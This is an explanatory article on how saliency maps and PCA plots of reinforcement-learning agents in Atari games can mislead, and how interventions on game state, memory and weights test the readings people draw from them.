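# Misleading visualisations of reinforcement-learning agents and how interventions test them

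## What the pictures show and what it takes to test them

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by reward. The program, or agent, chooses actions in an environment, such as a video game, and a training procedure adjusts it so that actions that led to reward become more likely. In most of the cases that follow, the agent is a neural network, which turns an image of the screen into a choice of action using a large number of numerical weights set by training rather than by a person. Nobody can read a strategy directly from those weights, so researchers make pictures, such as heat maps laid over the game screen or scatter plots of the activity inside the network. A viewer then forms a reading of the picture, which is a claim about the agent, for example that it aims at a gap in a wall or keeps track of where its enemies are.

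Researchers can easily come up with readings like these but seldom check them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that eleven papers had supported with heat maps, and found more direct experimental evidence for only three. They recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses. Testing such a hypothesis requires an intervention, which means changing something on purpose and watching what the agent does.

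### One frame of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of bricks. In one example frame, the ball is falling, the paddle is somewhat to its right, and a column of bricks is missing at the left edge of the wall.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, trained an agent that can serve as the example. It receives the frame as an 80 by 80 grid of grey values, 6,400 numbers in all. Four layers of learned filters condense the grid, and a layer of 256 units combines the result with what it carried over from earlier frames. The activations of the units between input and output make up the network's hidden state. This network is recurrent, so its hidden state includes a memory that passes from one step to the next. The agent has a use for it here, because a still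 frame shows where the ball is and gives no hint of which way it is moving. (Other Atari agents get round this by taking in the last four frames at once.)

The final layer produces one number for each action: left, right, stay put, launch the ball. These raw scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. The result is the policy, π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. One further output estimates the value function, V(s), which is the reward the agent can expect from here on:

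V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Each r is the reward at a later step, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. Greydanus and colleagues used 0.99, so a brick that the ball hits a hundred steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as one it hits immediately.

Some agents have no separate policy output and instead pick the action with the highest estimated action value, Q(s,a), which is the expected reward after taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An action's advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better or worse it is than the policy's average. These definitions are standard. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) uses the same state-value and action-value functions in its review of more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents.

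### Three heat maps of the same frame

A saliency map scores each part of the frame by how much it affects the agent's output. Researchers have drawn many of these maps using one of three methods, which differ in what they do to the frame.

Jacobian saliency makes the smallest possible change. For each pixel it takes the derivative of an output with respect to that pixel's brightness and ignores the sign. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with separate streams for value and advantage and drew one map for each:

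|∇ₛ V(s)| and |∇ₛ A(s,a′)|, where a′ is the action with the highest advantage.

In Enduro, a racing game, the value map was bright on the score and near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was bright mainly when a car was directly in front, which is when the choice of action matters. But maps of this type are often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which points in whatever direction changes the output fastest. A step in that direction tends to lead away from anything that looks like a real game screen.

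Their own method, perturbation saliency, blurs a small patch. Let I be the current frame, B a blurred copy of the whole frame, and M a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen location and fades to 0 around it. The altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Far from the chosen spot the frame stays as it was, and at the spot it turns into the blurred copy. The network runs on both versions, with all the earlier frames left alone. If u stands for the list of logits, the saliency of the location is

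S = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

or half the sum of the squared changes. For the value function, the same formula applies with V in place of u. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which for an 80 by 80 frame comes to 256 blurred versions, and coloured the screen accordingly. They interpret the blur as uncertainty about position: a smeared ball could be anywhere in the smear.

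Brightness on the map measures how much the logits change, and some changes in the logits have no effect on play. Suppose that blurring the ball moves the logit for "left" from 2 to 1 and the logit for "right" from 1 to 2. The agent's preference has reversed, and S = ½(1 + 1) = 1. Now suppose that blurring another patch adds 1 to all four logits. Then S = ½ × 4 = 2, twice as bright, but every action keeps the same probability because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because the maps came out sharper.

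Object saliency works with whole things on the screen. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, located each object by matching it against stored templates, painted it over with the background colour to get a new state sₒ, and computed

w = Q(s,a) − Q(sₒ,a).

A positive w means that the estimated reward falls when the object disappears, so Iyer and colleagues count the object as "good" for the agent; a negative w marks it as "bad". In Ms. Pacman, the resulting map shades pellets, cherries and ghosts, whereas the pixel-level map showed a vague cloud. People still found the object maps hard to interpret. When 40 participants watched a short clip and were asked whether a set of maps came from it, 61% of their answers were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

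Object saliency also mixes up how good the situation is with which action is best. For the submarine game Seaquest, Wang and colleagues report an average state value of about 15, but an average gap of only about 0.04 between the best action and the second best. An object whose removal lowers the Q of every action by 1 would stand out on the map, even though removing it would change no decision. An object whose removal lowers only the best action's Q by 0.05 would barely show, but removing it would change what the agent does in a typical state.

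### From 256 numbers to two

The second family of pictures plots the agent's hidden state, which is its memory. At each step, the Breakout agent's hidden state is a list of 256 numbers, or a point in 256-dimensional space. A few thousand steps of play give a cloud of points. A projection maps these points to two or three dimensions, and the viewer looks for clusters, loops or paths.

The commonest linear projection is principal component analysis, or PCA, and Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard derivation. Write hₜ for the hidden state at step t and h̄ for the average over n steps. The covariance matrix is

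C = 1/(n − 1) Σₜ (hₜ − h̄)(hₜ − h̄)ᵀ

For 256 units this is a 256 by 256 table. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and the other entries record how pairs of units vary together. PCA looks for the direction a, of length 1, along which the cloud is most spread out. The variance along a is aᵀCa, and the a that makes this largest solves

Ca = λa

so a is an eigenvector of C, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on down. Dividing one λ by the sum of all of them gives the share of variance that the component explains. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the first two components and leaves out the rest. (t-SNE is a non-linear alternative that tries to keep near neighbours together and does not preserve distances in general.)

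Principal component analysis works well for describing data. Jolliffe and Cadima apply it to nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth, and two components capture over 95% of the variation, the first mostly reflecting overall size and the second shape. Problems arise when someone assumes that the largest component of an agent's memory is what the agent uses to make decisions.

A principal component can explain nearly all the variance in an agent's memory without affecting its actions. In a made-up example, the memory has only two units, h₁ and h₂, which are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variances of 100 and 1. The agent moves right when h₂ is positive and left when h₂ is negative, and nothing else affects its action. Because the units are uncorrelated and h₁ has the larger variance, the first principal component is h₁ itself, which explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%. By the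 usual standards, a plot of h₁ alone is an excellent summary of the memory. Yet setting h₁ to zero, doubling it, or replacing it with its value from another step changes no actions, while flipping the sign of h₂, which holds the remaining 1% of the variance, reverses every action.

Rescaling does not help either. Jolliffe and Cadima point out that PCA depends on the units of measurement, and that the common remedy is to divide each variable by its standard deviation first. In the toy memory, that gives each unit a variance of 1 and half the total variance, but the plot still doesn't show that only one of them determines how the agent plays. Multiplying h₂ by 100 instead leaves its sign unchanged, so the agent plays exactly as before, but h₂ now has a variance of 10,000 and becomes the first component.

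A plot of a trained network's top principal components can hide a feature that the network computes accurately. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy to compute (a linear function) and one hard (a highly non-linear function). It got both right on new data, yet in the last layer before the output the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. When the top components were plotted, the points formed clear clusters by the easy feature but showed no visible order by the hard one. This was partly because the network learned the easy feature first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. The network was a simple classifier, not a game-playing agent, but the group found similar biases in other kinds of network. The problem is not limited to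 PCA. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), warns that autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild the hidden state, also favour high-variance features and may neglect others that matter to the computation.

### Four places to intervene

Atrey and colleagues represent an agent playing a game as a chain of causes. The game has an internal state, which includes the ball's position, the remaining bricks and the score. The game program turns that state into pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits give an action. An experimenter can intervene on the game state or the pixels, and can also change the network's memory or weights.

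Changing pixels shows how the network responds to a given image. It is easy to do, and the saliency methods already do it, but the game may be unable to produce the altered image. For example, no Breakout screen contains a half-smeared ball or a ball-shaped hole. Such a frame is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike anything the agent encountered in training, so a large response to it may have little to do with ordinary play.

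Changing pixels can also test behaviour, if researchers then let the agent keep playing and measure its score. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Breakout agents trained with four algorithms. They added up the saliency on each object and found that the bricks received about 60% of it in DQN and QR-DQN agents, but about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, they altered a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents. The result is persuasive because the QR-DQN agents had been scoring about as well as the A2C and PPO agents, so the difference could not be seen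 from the score alone. The test shows that some agents depend on how the bricks look, but not what they use the bricks for.

Testing that requires changing the game state and letting the game draw the new screen. This is awkward with the original Atari emulators because they don't expose the state. *ToyBox* (2018) is a set of rewritten Atari games in which a researcher can alter the state at any point and then let the agent resume play. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues kept the original games and overwrote their working memory while the games ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, this lets them stop every car.

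An intervention produces a counterfactual state, identical to an observed one except for the chosen change, which researchers can use to test whether the agent's behaviour follows the feature named in an interpretation of the picture. Keeping everything else identical is hard. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" when it disturbs more than it was meant to. For example, teleporting the player to a new spot also changes the distance to every enemy. A fall in score is ambiguous too, since the altered game may just be harder. Blüml and colleagues address this by choosing changes that simplify the game, and they had 128 people play the changed games to check whether human scores fell.

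Interventions on memory change the agent's internal state without changing the screen. Greydanus and colleagues tried a mild one, shrinking the memory vector by 1% at each moment and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, it changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, but they cautioned that the policy might be sensitive to any kind of disturbance at that moment. Shrinking the whole vector also doesn't isolate the effect of any one direction. Changing only one direction, as with h₁ and h₂ above, can show whether it carries information the agent acts on. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as representing something if an observer can reliably decode the information from it and if altering the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. A scatter plot can at best provide evidence for the first condition.

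Researchers can also intervene on the weights. If a behaviour disappears when a connection is removed, that is evidence that the behaviour needed the connection, although the damage may spread further than intended. Scrambling the weights tests the saliency map itself. If the map looks much the same after the network has lost everything it learned, it did not show what the network had learned. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) credits Adebayo and colleagues with introducing such sanity checks for image classifiers. They found that some methods produce maps that can be insensitive to the network's parameters. Such a map may be tracing the edges in the image, which would look plausible on any game. Beylier and colleagues guard against this by drawing their maps from the same set of frames throughout training, so any change in the maps must come from a change in the weights.

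### An accurate map and a true reading

Whether the map accurately records the network's sensitivity is a separate question from whether someone's interpretation of it is true.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* gives the usual criterion for accuracy, which is that a faithful explanation picks out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Whether a region influences the output depends on how it is changed. Suppose an output rises with the brightness x of the ball as min(1, 10x), so that it levels off once the ball is faintly visible. At full brightness the derivative is zero, so the Jacobian map is dark on the ball. Painting the ball out drops the output from 1 to 0, so the object map is bright. Each map is correct about the change it measures, but neither should be taken to show the effect of a different change.

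Some attribution methods, which divide a model's output among its inputs, fail even on small changes to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) focuses on methods whose scores must add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a baseline, such as a black image. Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular examples. For a model with a single input and f(x) = x² − x, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1 give a score of f(1) − f(0) = 0. Yet the slope of f at x = 1 is 1, so the model does respond when the input changes. The general theorem covers methods that have this adding-up property and are also linear. For reasonably flexible models, and without further assumptions, a user of such a method cannot count on doing better than random guessing about how the model responds near the input.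 This limit does not apply to plain gradients for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly many times.

Even when a map accurately shows where a network is sensitive, the natural reading of it can be wrong. Blüml and colleagues mention Pong agents whose maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, but the agents actually use the opponent's paddle to work out how high the ball is. The best-known reading of Breakout maps, that agents aim at tunnels in the wall, also goes beyond what the maps show. It is a claim about objects and purposes over a long stretch of play, whereas each map covers a single frame.

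If the ball is the brightest thing on the map for the frame with the falling ball, the agent may be working out from the ball's position where it will land and sending the paddle there. Or it may have memorised a sequence of moves that starts when the ball reaches a certain height. Blurring the ball would change what either agent does, so either could produce this map. To tell them apart, a researcher can start play from a counterfactual state in which the ball is at the same height but further to the left, and the paddle is where it was. The first agent will move the paddle to the new landing point, and the second will move it to the old one.

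## Breakout and Amidar: saliency readings tested by changing the game

### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Several of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues collected are versions of the idea that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. They found the claims by searching papers that cite the original work on four kinds of saliency map: the Jacobian, perturbation and object maps described above, and attention maps. An attention map shows how heavily a built-in component of the network weights each region of the image. Of the 90 papers, 11 used saliency maps as evidence about what an agent was doing.

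All 46 claims treat a bright region as the thing the agent is focusing on. Forty also offer an explanation, such as what the agent has learned or why it makes a certain move. Only three claims came with an experiment. Two of these were by Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorised routes. They added an extra pellet beside Ms. Pacman's usual path and turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down in Space Invaders, and both agents behaved as before. The third was a claim by Rupprecht and colleagues that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. They watched it play more games and saw that it mostly died of suffocation. This is useful evidence, but they did not change the game.

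The figure of three in 46, or 7%, depends somewhat on counting claims rather than papers. Seventeen of the claims come from a single paper by Yang and colleagues, which goes through Enduro, Ms. Pacman and Frostbite almost frame by frame. Two of the 11 papers reported an experiment, which is still a low rate.

Atrey and colleagues also object to the wording of these claims, many of which they call subjective. Their example is "aiming". No saliency method defines aiming, so nobody can measure how much of it a map contains or compare two agents on it. Two claims by Nikulin and colleagues about Breakout networks illustrate the problem. One network's map lit up the end of a finished tunnel, and they took this to mean that the network regarded shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy. The other's map lit up the top of the screen after several bricks had gone, and they guessed that this network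 had no concept of a tunnel and was just hitting where it had hit before. Nothing in the pictures seems to prevent someone from swapping the two explanations.

Atrey and colleagues argue that other claims are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could show them to be false. Their example is a claim by Zahavy and colleagues about Seaquest, a game in which the player is supposed to rescue divers. Zahavy and colleagues say that the agent notices a diver but that the diver is "misunderstood as an enemy". An agent that understood the diver correctly and shot anyway would behave the same way. The criticism of the wording is fair, but the underlying idea can be tested. A researcher could put a diver and an enemy in the same place on otherwise identical screens and compare how often the agent fires. This would test whether the agent treats the two alike, without relying on the word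 "misunderstood".

### Turning a reading into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form for such claims:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ agent has learned {representation R} resulting in {behaviour B}

For the tunnel, the claim is that the bricks are salient (X), so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel (R), which results in it moving the paddle to hit the ball there (B). X can be measured by averaging the saliency inside a box around the object, and B can be observed in play. R is harder to test because nobody can observe it directly. The prediction used to test it relies on the network's weights staying fixed after training. If the network has learned to recognise tunnels, it should recognise one anywhere, so a tunnel in a new place should be about as salient as the old one.

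To test this, someone has to move the tunnel without disturbing anything else that matters. Atrey and colleagues sort interventions by how much they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | teleporting the player |

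Most saliency methods work by distorting the input, whereas mirroring the Breakout board changes the game state. The game then draws the result, so the agent sees a proper Breakout screen that still contains a tunnel. An intervention's row depends on the reading being tested. Sliding the bricks sideways keeps the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball, so it would be fat-hand for any claim about distance.

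Atrey and colleagues made such changes in *ToyBox*, a suite of games written to imitate the Atari originals, whose source code is not available. Tosch, Clary and colleagues checked the imitations by training thirty agents per game on each version. In Breakout and Amidar, the agents did about equally well on both. ToyBox has only three games, whereas Blüml and colleagues now offer more than 224 variations across more than 33 games by overwriting the memory of the originals.

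As Atrey and colleagues acknowledge, a skilled editor could also slide the bricks by changing pixels, and the agent would receive the same image. For a test on a single frame, the image only has to correspond to a possible state of the game. But changing the game's state also makes the ball bounce off the bricks in their new positions, so the experimenter can let the agent keep playing.

### The tunnel in a new place

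For their own experiments, Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. In the original Breakout frame, the tunnel through the bricks was bright on the perturbation map. They then made one version of the frame with only the bricks mirrored and another with the bricks, ball and paddle all mirrored. The brightness around the tunnel did not carry over to either version.

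They also slid the wall sideways by small amounts and measured the saliency on the tunnel at each position. The saliency fell as the wall moved left and rose as it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they moved it and the ball to the far left to check whether the agent was responding only to tunnels near the paddle. The pattern still did not mirror the original. They concluded that the saliency depended on where things were on the screen, and that the presence of a tunnel could not account for it.

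Failing the sliding test is weaker evidence than failing under full mirroring, because even an agent that aims at every tunnel could fail the sliding test. Suppose that a visible gap raises such an agent's logit for "left" by 1 for every 10 pixels the paddle must travel left to send the ball there, and that blurring the gap removes this effect. The saliency is then ½ × 1² = 0.5 when the paddle must travel 10 pixels and ½ × 3² = 4.5 when it must travel 30. The tunnel is nine times as bright in the second case, although the agent is aiming at it in both. Mirroring the whole board avoids this problem because the paddle must travel the same distance in the opposite direction.

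The reading was about where the agent hits the ball, which none of this measures. The first *ToyBox* paper, from 2018, did measure it, on two agents trained with a different algorithm, PPO. For each brick, Foley, Tosch and colleagues removed all the others in its column, so that one more hit would finish a tunnel. They gave the agent one life and four minutes of game time, repeated each test 30 times, and recorded how long the remaining brick lasted. An agent that exploits tunnels should finish them quickly anywhere on the board.

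The median time ranged from 17 steps for some bricks to 400 for others. The agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side, and the one trained for 50 million steps sent it up the centre column, whatever the arrangement of the bricks. Foley and colleagues rejected the hypothesis. Both agents were competent, and the second averaged 777 points, compared with 864 for clearing both levels of the game.

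A separate test showed that the agents weren't simply replaying a memorised sequence of moves. The researchers launched the ball at angles 5 degrees apart all around the circle, including many that the agents may never have met in training, and the agents usually returned it. The exceptions were a perfectly horizontal ball, which never reaches the paddle or the bricks, and a nearly vertical one, which the better agent sometimes got stuck bouncing up and down the middle of the board. So the agents could follow a ball, but they tended to hit it to certain places. Repeated hits in one place eventually open a tunnel, and someone watching the game would probably describe that as a tunnelling strategy.

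### Amidar's score display

Amidar is a maze game resembling Pac-Man, in which the player tries to cover every passage while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's figure, although the score has no effect on anything in the maze. Because the game is deterministic, an agent could use the score as a clock, learning for example to turn left when it reaches a certain number. The researchers hypothesised that the agent uses the score as a guide and so follows similar paths from game to game.

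They changed the displayed number in four ways, ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 time steps, and recorded both the reward and the average saliency in a box around the score. For each manipulation they then asked whether the change in reward, compared with an ordinary game, went along with the change in saliency. With object saliency, the correlations were:

| Displayed score | r | p |
|---|---|---|
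| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Random number from 1 to 200, new every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | 0.20 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

All four manipulations lowered the reward by different amounts, usually by making the agent die early. The saliency of the score stayed close to its normal course throughout, so someone looking only at the maps could hardly have told which agents were doing badly.

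Atrey and colleagues write that only one of these four correlations was significant, but by their own figures three were. Their conclusion still holds, because even the largest correlation, 0.274, accounts for only about 7.5% of the variance. The p-values also deserve little weight. They match a calculation that treats the 1,000 time steps as independent observations, although accumulated reward barely changes from one step to the next. When an agent died early, the researchers carried its last reward forward and set its saliency to zero, which may by itself produce some correlation between the two.

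The saliency maps correctly indicated that the score display affected the agent, since changing the display made the agent play worse. Few people would have thought to check the score without the map, although the experiment is usually cited as a failure of saliency maps. The map could not show how the agent used the number, because object saliency measures the effect of painting the score out, and that effect may be equally large whether the digits are right or wrong. The results are consistent with an agent that uses the score as a clock, but also with one that plays worse whenever it sees an unfamiliar number.

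### Enemies near and far

In the saliency maps, Amidar's enemies seemed to get brighter as they approached the player. This suggested the third hypothesis, that the agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and so avoid them. To check whether the pattern was real, Atrey and colleagues recorded the saliency of all five enemies and their distance from the player over 1,000 frames. Then they moved salient enemies nearer to the player or further away and measured the saliency again. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency. A negative number means that closer enemies tended to be brighter, and an asterisk marks a p-value of about 0.01 or less.

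| Enemy | Object map, observed | Object map, enemy moved | Perturbation map, observed | Perturbation map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 |

The numbers that Atrey and colleagues report are less clear-cut than their summary, which says there is clearly no correlation and presents the case as one where people saw a pattern that was not there. On the object maps, enemy 4 got brighter when it was close, while enemy 3 got slightly dimmer. (The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.03, since its published p-value is 0.35.) On the perturbation maps, all five enemies were brighter when close. The correlations are weak, but viewers who thought near enemies looked brighter on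 the perturbation maps were right.

This arguably makes the experiment a better advertisement for intervention. There was a pattern in ordinary play, and it mostly vanished when the researchers moved the enemies themselves. Something else that varied along with distance, perhaps the place in the maze or the stage of the game, may have been producing it. The exception is enemy 1 on the perturbation maps, at −0.126. One such result among ten is not much to go on, but enemy 1 was also salient more often than the others and therefore supplied more data. (The corresponding figures for Jacobian maps are zero throughout, including the p-values. A correlation of zero should have a p-value of 1, so these numbers are best ignored.)

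Here too the experiment measured brightness but not the behaviour, which in this case was avoiding enemies. Tosch and colleagues tested that behaviour in the 2019 *ToyBox* paper. In ordinary Amidar, the enemies appear to follow fixed loops, so an agent can stay alive by learning those loops. The researchers took trained agents and replaced the loops with other movement rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. At first, the agent they examined did surprisingly well because it used the game's jump button to get past the enemies. When the researchers disabled jumping, the agent died quickly under every rule except the fixed loops it had trained on. They suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies.

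If that is right, the distance to an enemy gives the agent little information beyond the enemy's fixed schedule, and the moved-enemy test is harder to interpret. An enemy following a fixed loop is never where Atrey and colleagues put it at that point in the game, so the agent was responding to a screen unlike any it had met in training. Letting play continue after moving the enemy would not have helped, because movement is stored as a list of positions and the enemy jumps back to the next one.

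### When a prediction fails

A failed prediction does not by itself show where the mistake is. The map may be inaccurate, or it may be accurate while the agent uses something other than the concept the viewer had in mind.

Breakout illustrates the second possibility. Suppose an agent usually opens its tunnels near the left edge, and training has made some of its filters sensitive to missing bricks there. Blurring a gap then changes the logits only if the gap is at the left edge. The saliency map shows this correctly, but calling the bright patch a tunnel is a mistake, because the network is responding to a certain arrangement of pixels at a certain place. The PPO agents favour particular spots, which fits this account well. Atrey and colleagues also allow for it, noting that an agent's concepts may be quite different from those of the people who study it.

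Ruling out an inaccurate map is harder. In the score experiment, all three kinds of map gave similar results, so a quirk of one method is an unlikely explanation, but all three could share a flaw. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that checking a map properly requires independent knowledge of how the system works, which nobody has for trained networks. So they used a complicated system that people do understand, the Atari console itself. They rebuilt it in software that supplies gradients and exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games.

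Maier and colleagues' demonstration includes a map that is known to be wrong. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero at every pixel, because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, and an infinitely small push does not change it. Read naively, the map would mean that the joystick does nothing. When they smoothed over the jumps between positions, the gradient appeared on exactly the edges of the cannon that move. They have not yet applied this to a trained agent or compared the popular saliency methods.

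The three experiments cover two games and one training algorithm, and Atrey and colleagues picked the hypotheses because they were popular or looked interesting, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often saliency readings fail. The networks also had no memory. Atrey and colleagues say the method would work poorly for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, because these can carry traces of earlier changes forward. Greydanus and colleagues had reported a "tunneling mode" in a recurrent agent. Atrey and colleagues showed that the tunnel reading fails for a similar agent, but they did not test the original one.

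Their verdict that saliency maps are "an exploratory tool" seems reasonable on this evidence, but such a tool is only useful if it leads to good hypotheses more often than guessing would, and nobody in this line of work has measured that. Maps also draw attention to things on the screen. An agent that has memorised a timetable has learned something that no single frame shows, and researchers had to change the enemies' movement to reveal it.

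### Sharper maps and tests over training

Researchers have continued to make saliency maps. Saulières groups 32 works under that heading and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of how the maps are used. One later approach tries to improve the map itself, and another adds experiments.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called SARFA. It was presented at the same conference as Atrey and colleagues' paper, so it is not a reply to that paper. SARFA addresses the weakness of object saliency described earlier, that an object can be bright because it affects every action's value. In one of the paper's chess positions, white wins material with a bishop move that doesn't involve the white queen. Removing the queen makes white's prospects worse whatever move white plays, so the older maps highlight the queen.

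SARFA compares actions with one another. Let â be the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the state with something removed. The first step converts the action values into relative preferences and measures how much the preference for â drops:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

The second step looks at the remaining actions alone. It computes their preferences relative to one another before and after the removal, and measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The final score is

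K = 1/(1 + D), S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

so a feature should score high if removing it hurts the chosen action in particular and leaves the others in much the same relation.

An invented example shows the effect. Three moves have values 2, 1 and 1, so the agent plays the first. Removing piece A lowers all three values by 1. Object saliency gives A a score of 1, while SARFA gives it 0, as intended. Removing piece B lowers only the first move's value, to 1. Object saliency again gives 1, and SARFA gives 0.39. Removing piece C leaves the first move's value at 2 but raises the second's to 3. Object saliency gives 0, and SARFA gives 0.46, which is more than it gives B, even though the second step was meant to play down features like C. The higher score may be right, since without C the agent would have played a different move. But then "relevant to this move" has more than one meaning, and the formula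 uses one that nobody deliberately chose.

Puri and colleagues evaluated SARFA mainly on chess, using Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Forty club-level players each tried to solve puzzles with or without a saliency map. They solved 57% with no map and 72% with a SARFA map. The older maps apparently made them worse at the puzzles, as they solved only 41% with maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25% with maps from Iyer and colleagues' object-saliency method. On another 100 puzzles, the pieces SARFA highlighted matched three experts' choices of important pieces more closely than those highlighted by the older methods.

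These tests show that SARFA highlights what good players consider important, but not whether the engine relies on the same pieces. Agreement with human concepts was an unreliable guide to the agent in Breakout. Puri and colleagues removed pieces that SARFA had marked as unimportant, and the maps agreed with the experts as well as before. This tests whether the map is stable, not whether a reading of it is correct. For Atari they show only example frames. They also note that a method based on removing things cannot show the importance of an absence, such as an empty square in chess. A tunnel in Breakout is also an absence, although blurring its edges does change it.

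Beylier and colleagues do test their readings, and the recoloured bricks described earlier are one instance. Their paper first appeared in November 2025 and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026. In place of single frames, it tracks how saliency shifts between objects over the whole of training. They mostly use a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share according to its contribution. An object's score is

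h(o) = average over frames of Σₖ Rₖ · Σₚ Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾

where Rₖ is the share of unit k in the last hidden layer, Rₚ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the share of that unit's activity that goes back to pixel p, and the inner sum runs over the pixels of object o. Fifty frames are enough to give a stable picture.

Replay buffers may explain why some Breakout agents depend on the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN learn from these stores of past play, which A2C and PPO lack. When Beylier and colleagues trained agents with buffers ranging from 100 to a million stored steps, agents with the largest buffers had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks, compared with about 25% for those with the smallest. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better when the bricks changed colour. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

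The researchers also tested agents on a version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball earned rewards and the second was a distraction. In another, both earned rewards. After training, each agent played 100 trials in which it could reach either ball but not both. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Much of this could be predicted from the rewards without a saliency map. The behaviour of agents trained with the unrewarded ball is more telling, because they kept some saliency on that ball and still sometimes went after it, which would not be expected from the rewards alone.

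A third test is less direct. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display, and the saliency maps gave more weight to the arm's sense of its own position than to vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agent had memorised the buttons' positions. They trained new agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, and these agents had significantly more saliency on the buttons. A second saliency method found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically conclusive. These results show what agents learn when the buttons move during training. Testing whether the original agents had memorised the positions would require moving the buttons after those agents were trained.

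The approach requires someone to list the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss relations such as distance and speed. It can show that an agent depends on the ball and the bricks, and recolouring can confirm this. Aiming at a tunnel involves a relation between the ball, the paddle and a gap, so it would not appear in the scores.

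## Pong: a planted cue found and a natural shortcut missed

### Hint pixels

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew beforehand what the maps should show. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. In each frame, they lit up the pixel that stood for the action a strong "expert" agent rated most probable. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's choices from the marked frames, using imitation rather than reward. An agent could do this very well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hints, so they had to learn from the game itself.

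Training stopped after three million frames, when all the agents scored at or above the human baseline. Greydanus and colleagues could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but they could in all three games by using their perturbation maps, which are made by blurring one small patch of the image at a time.

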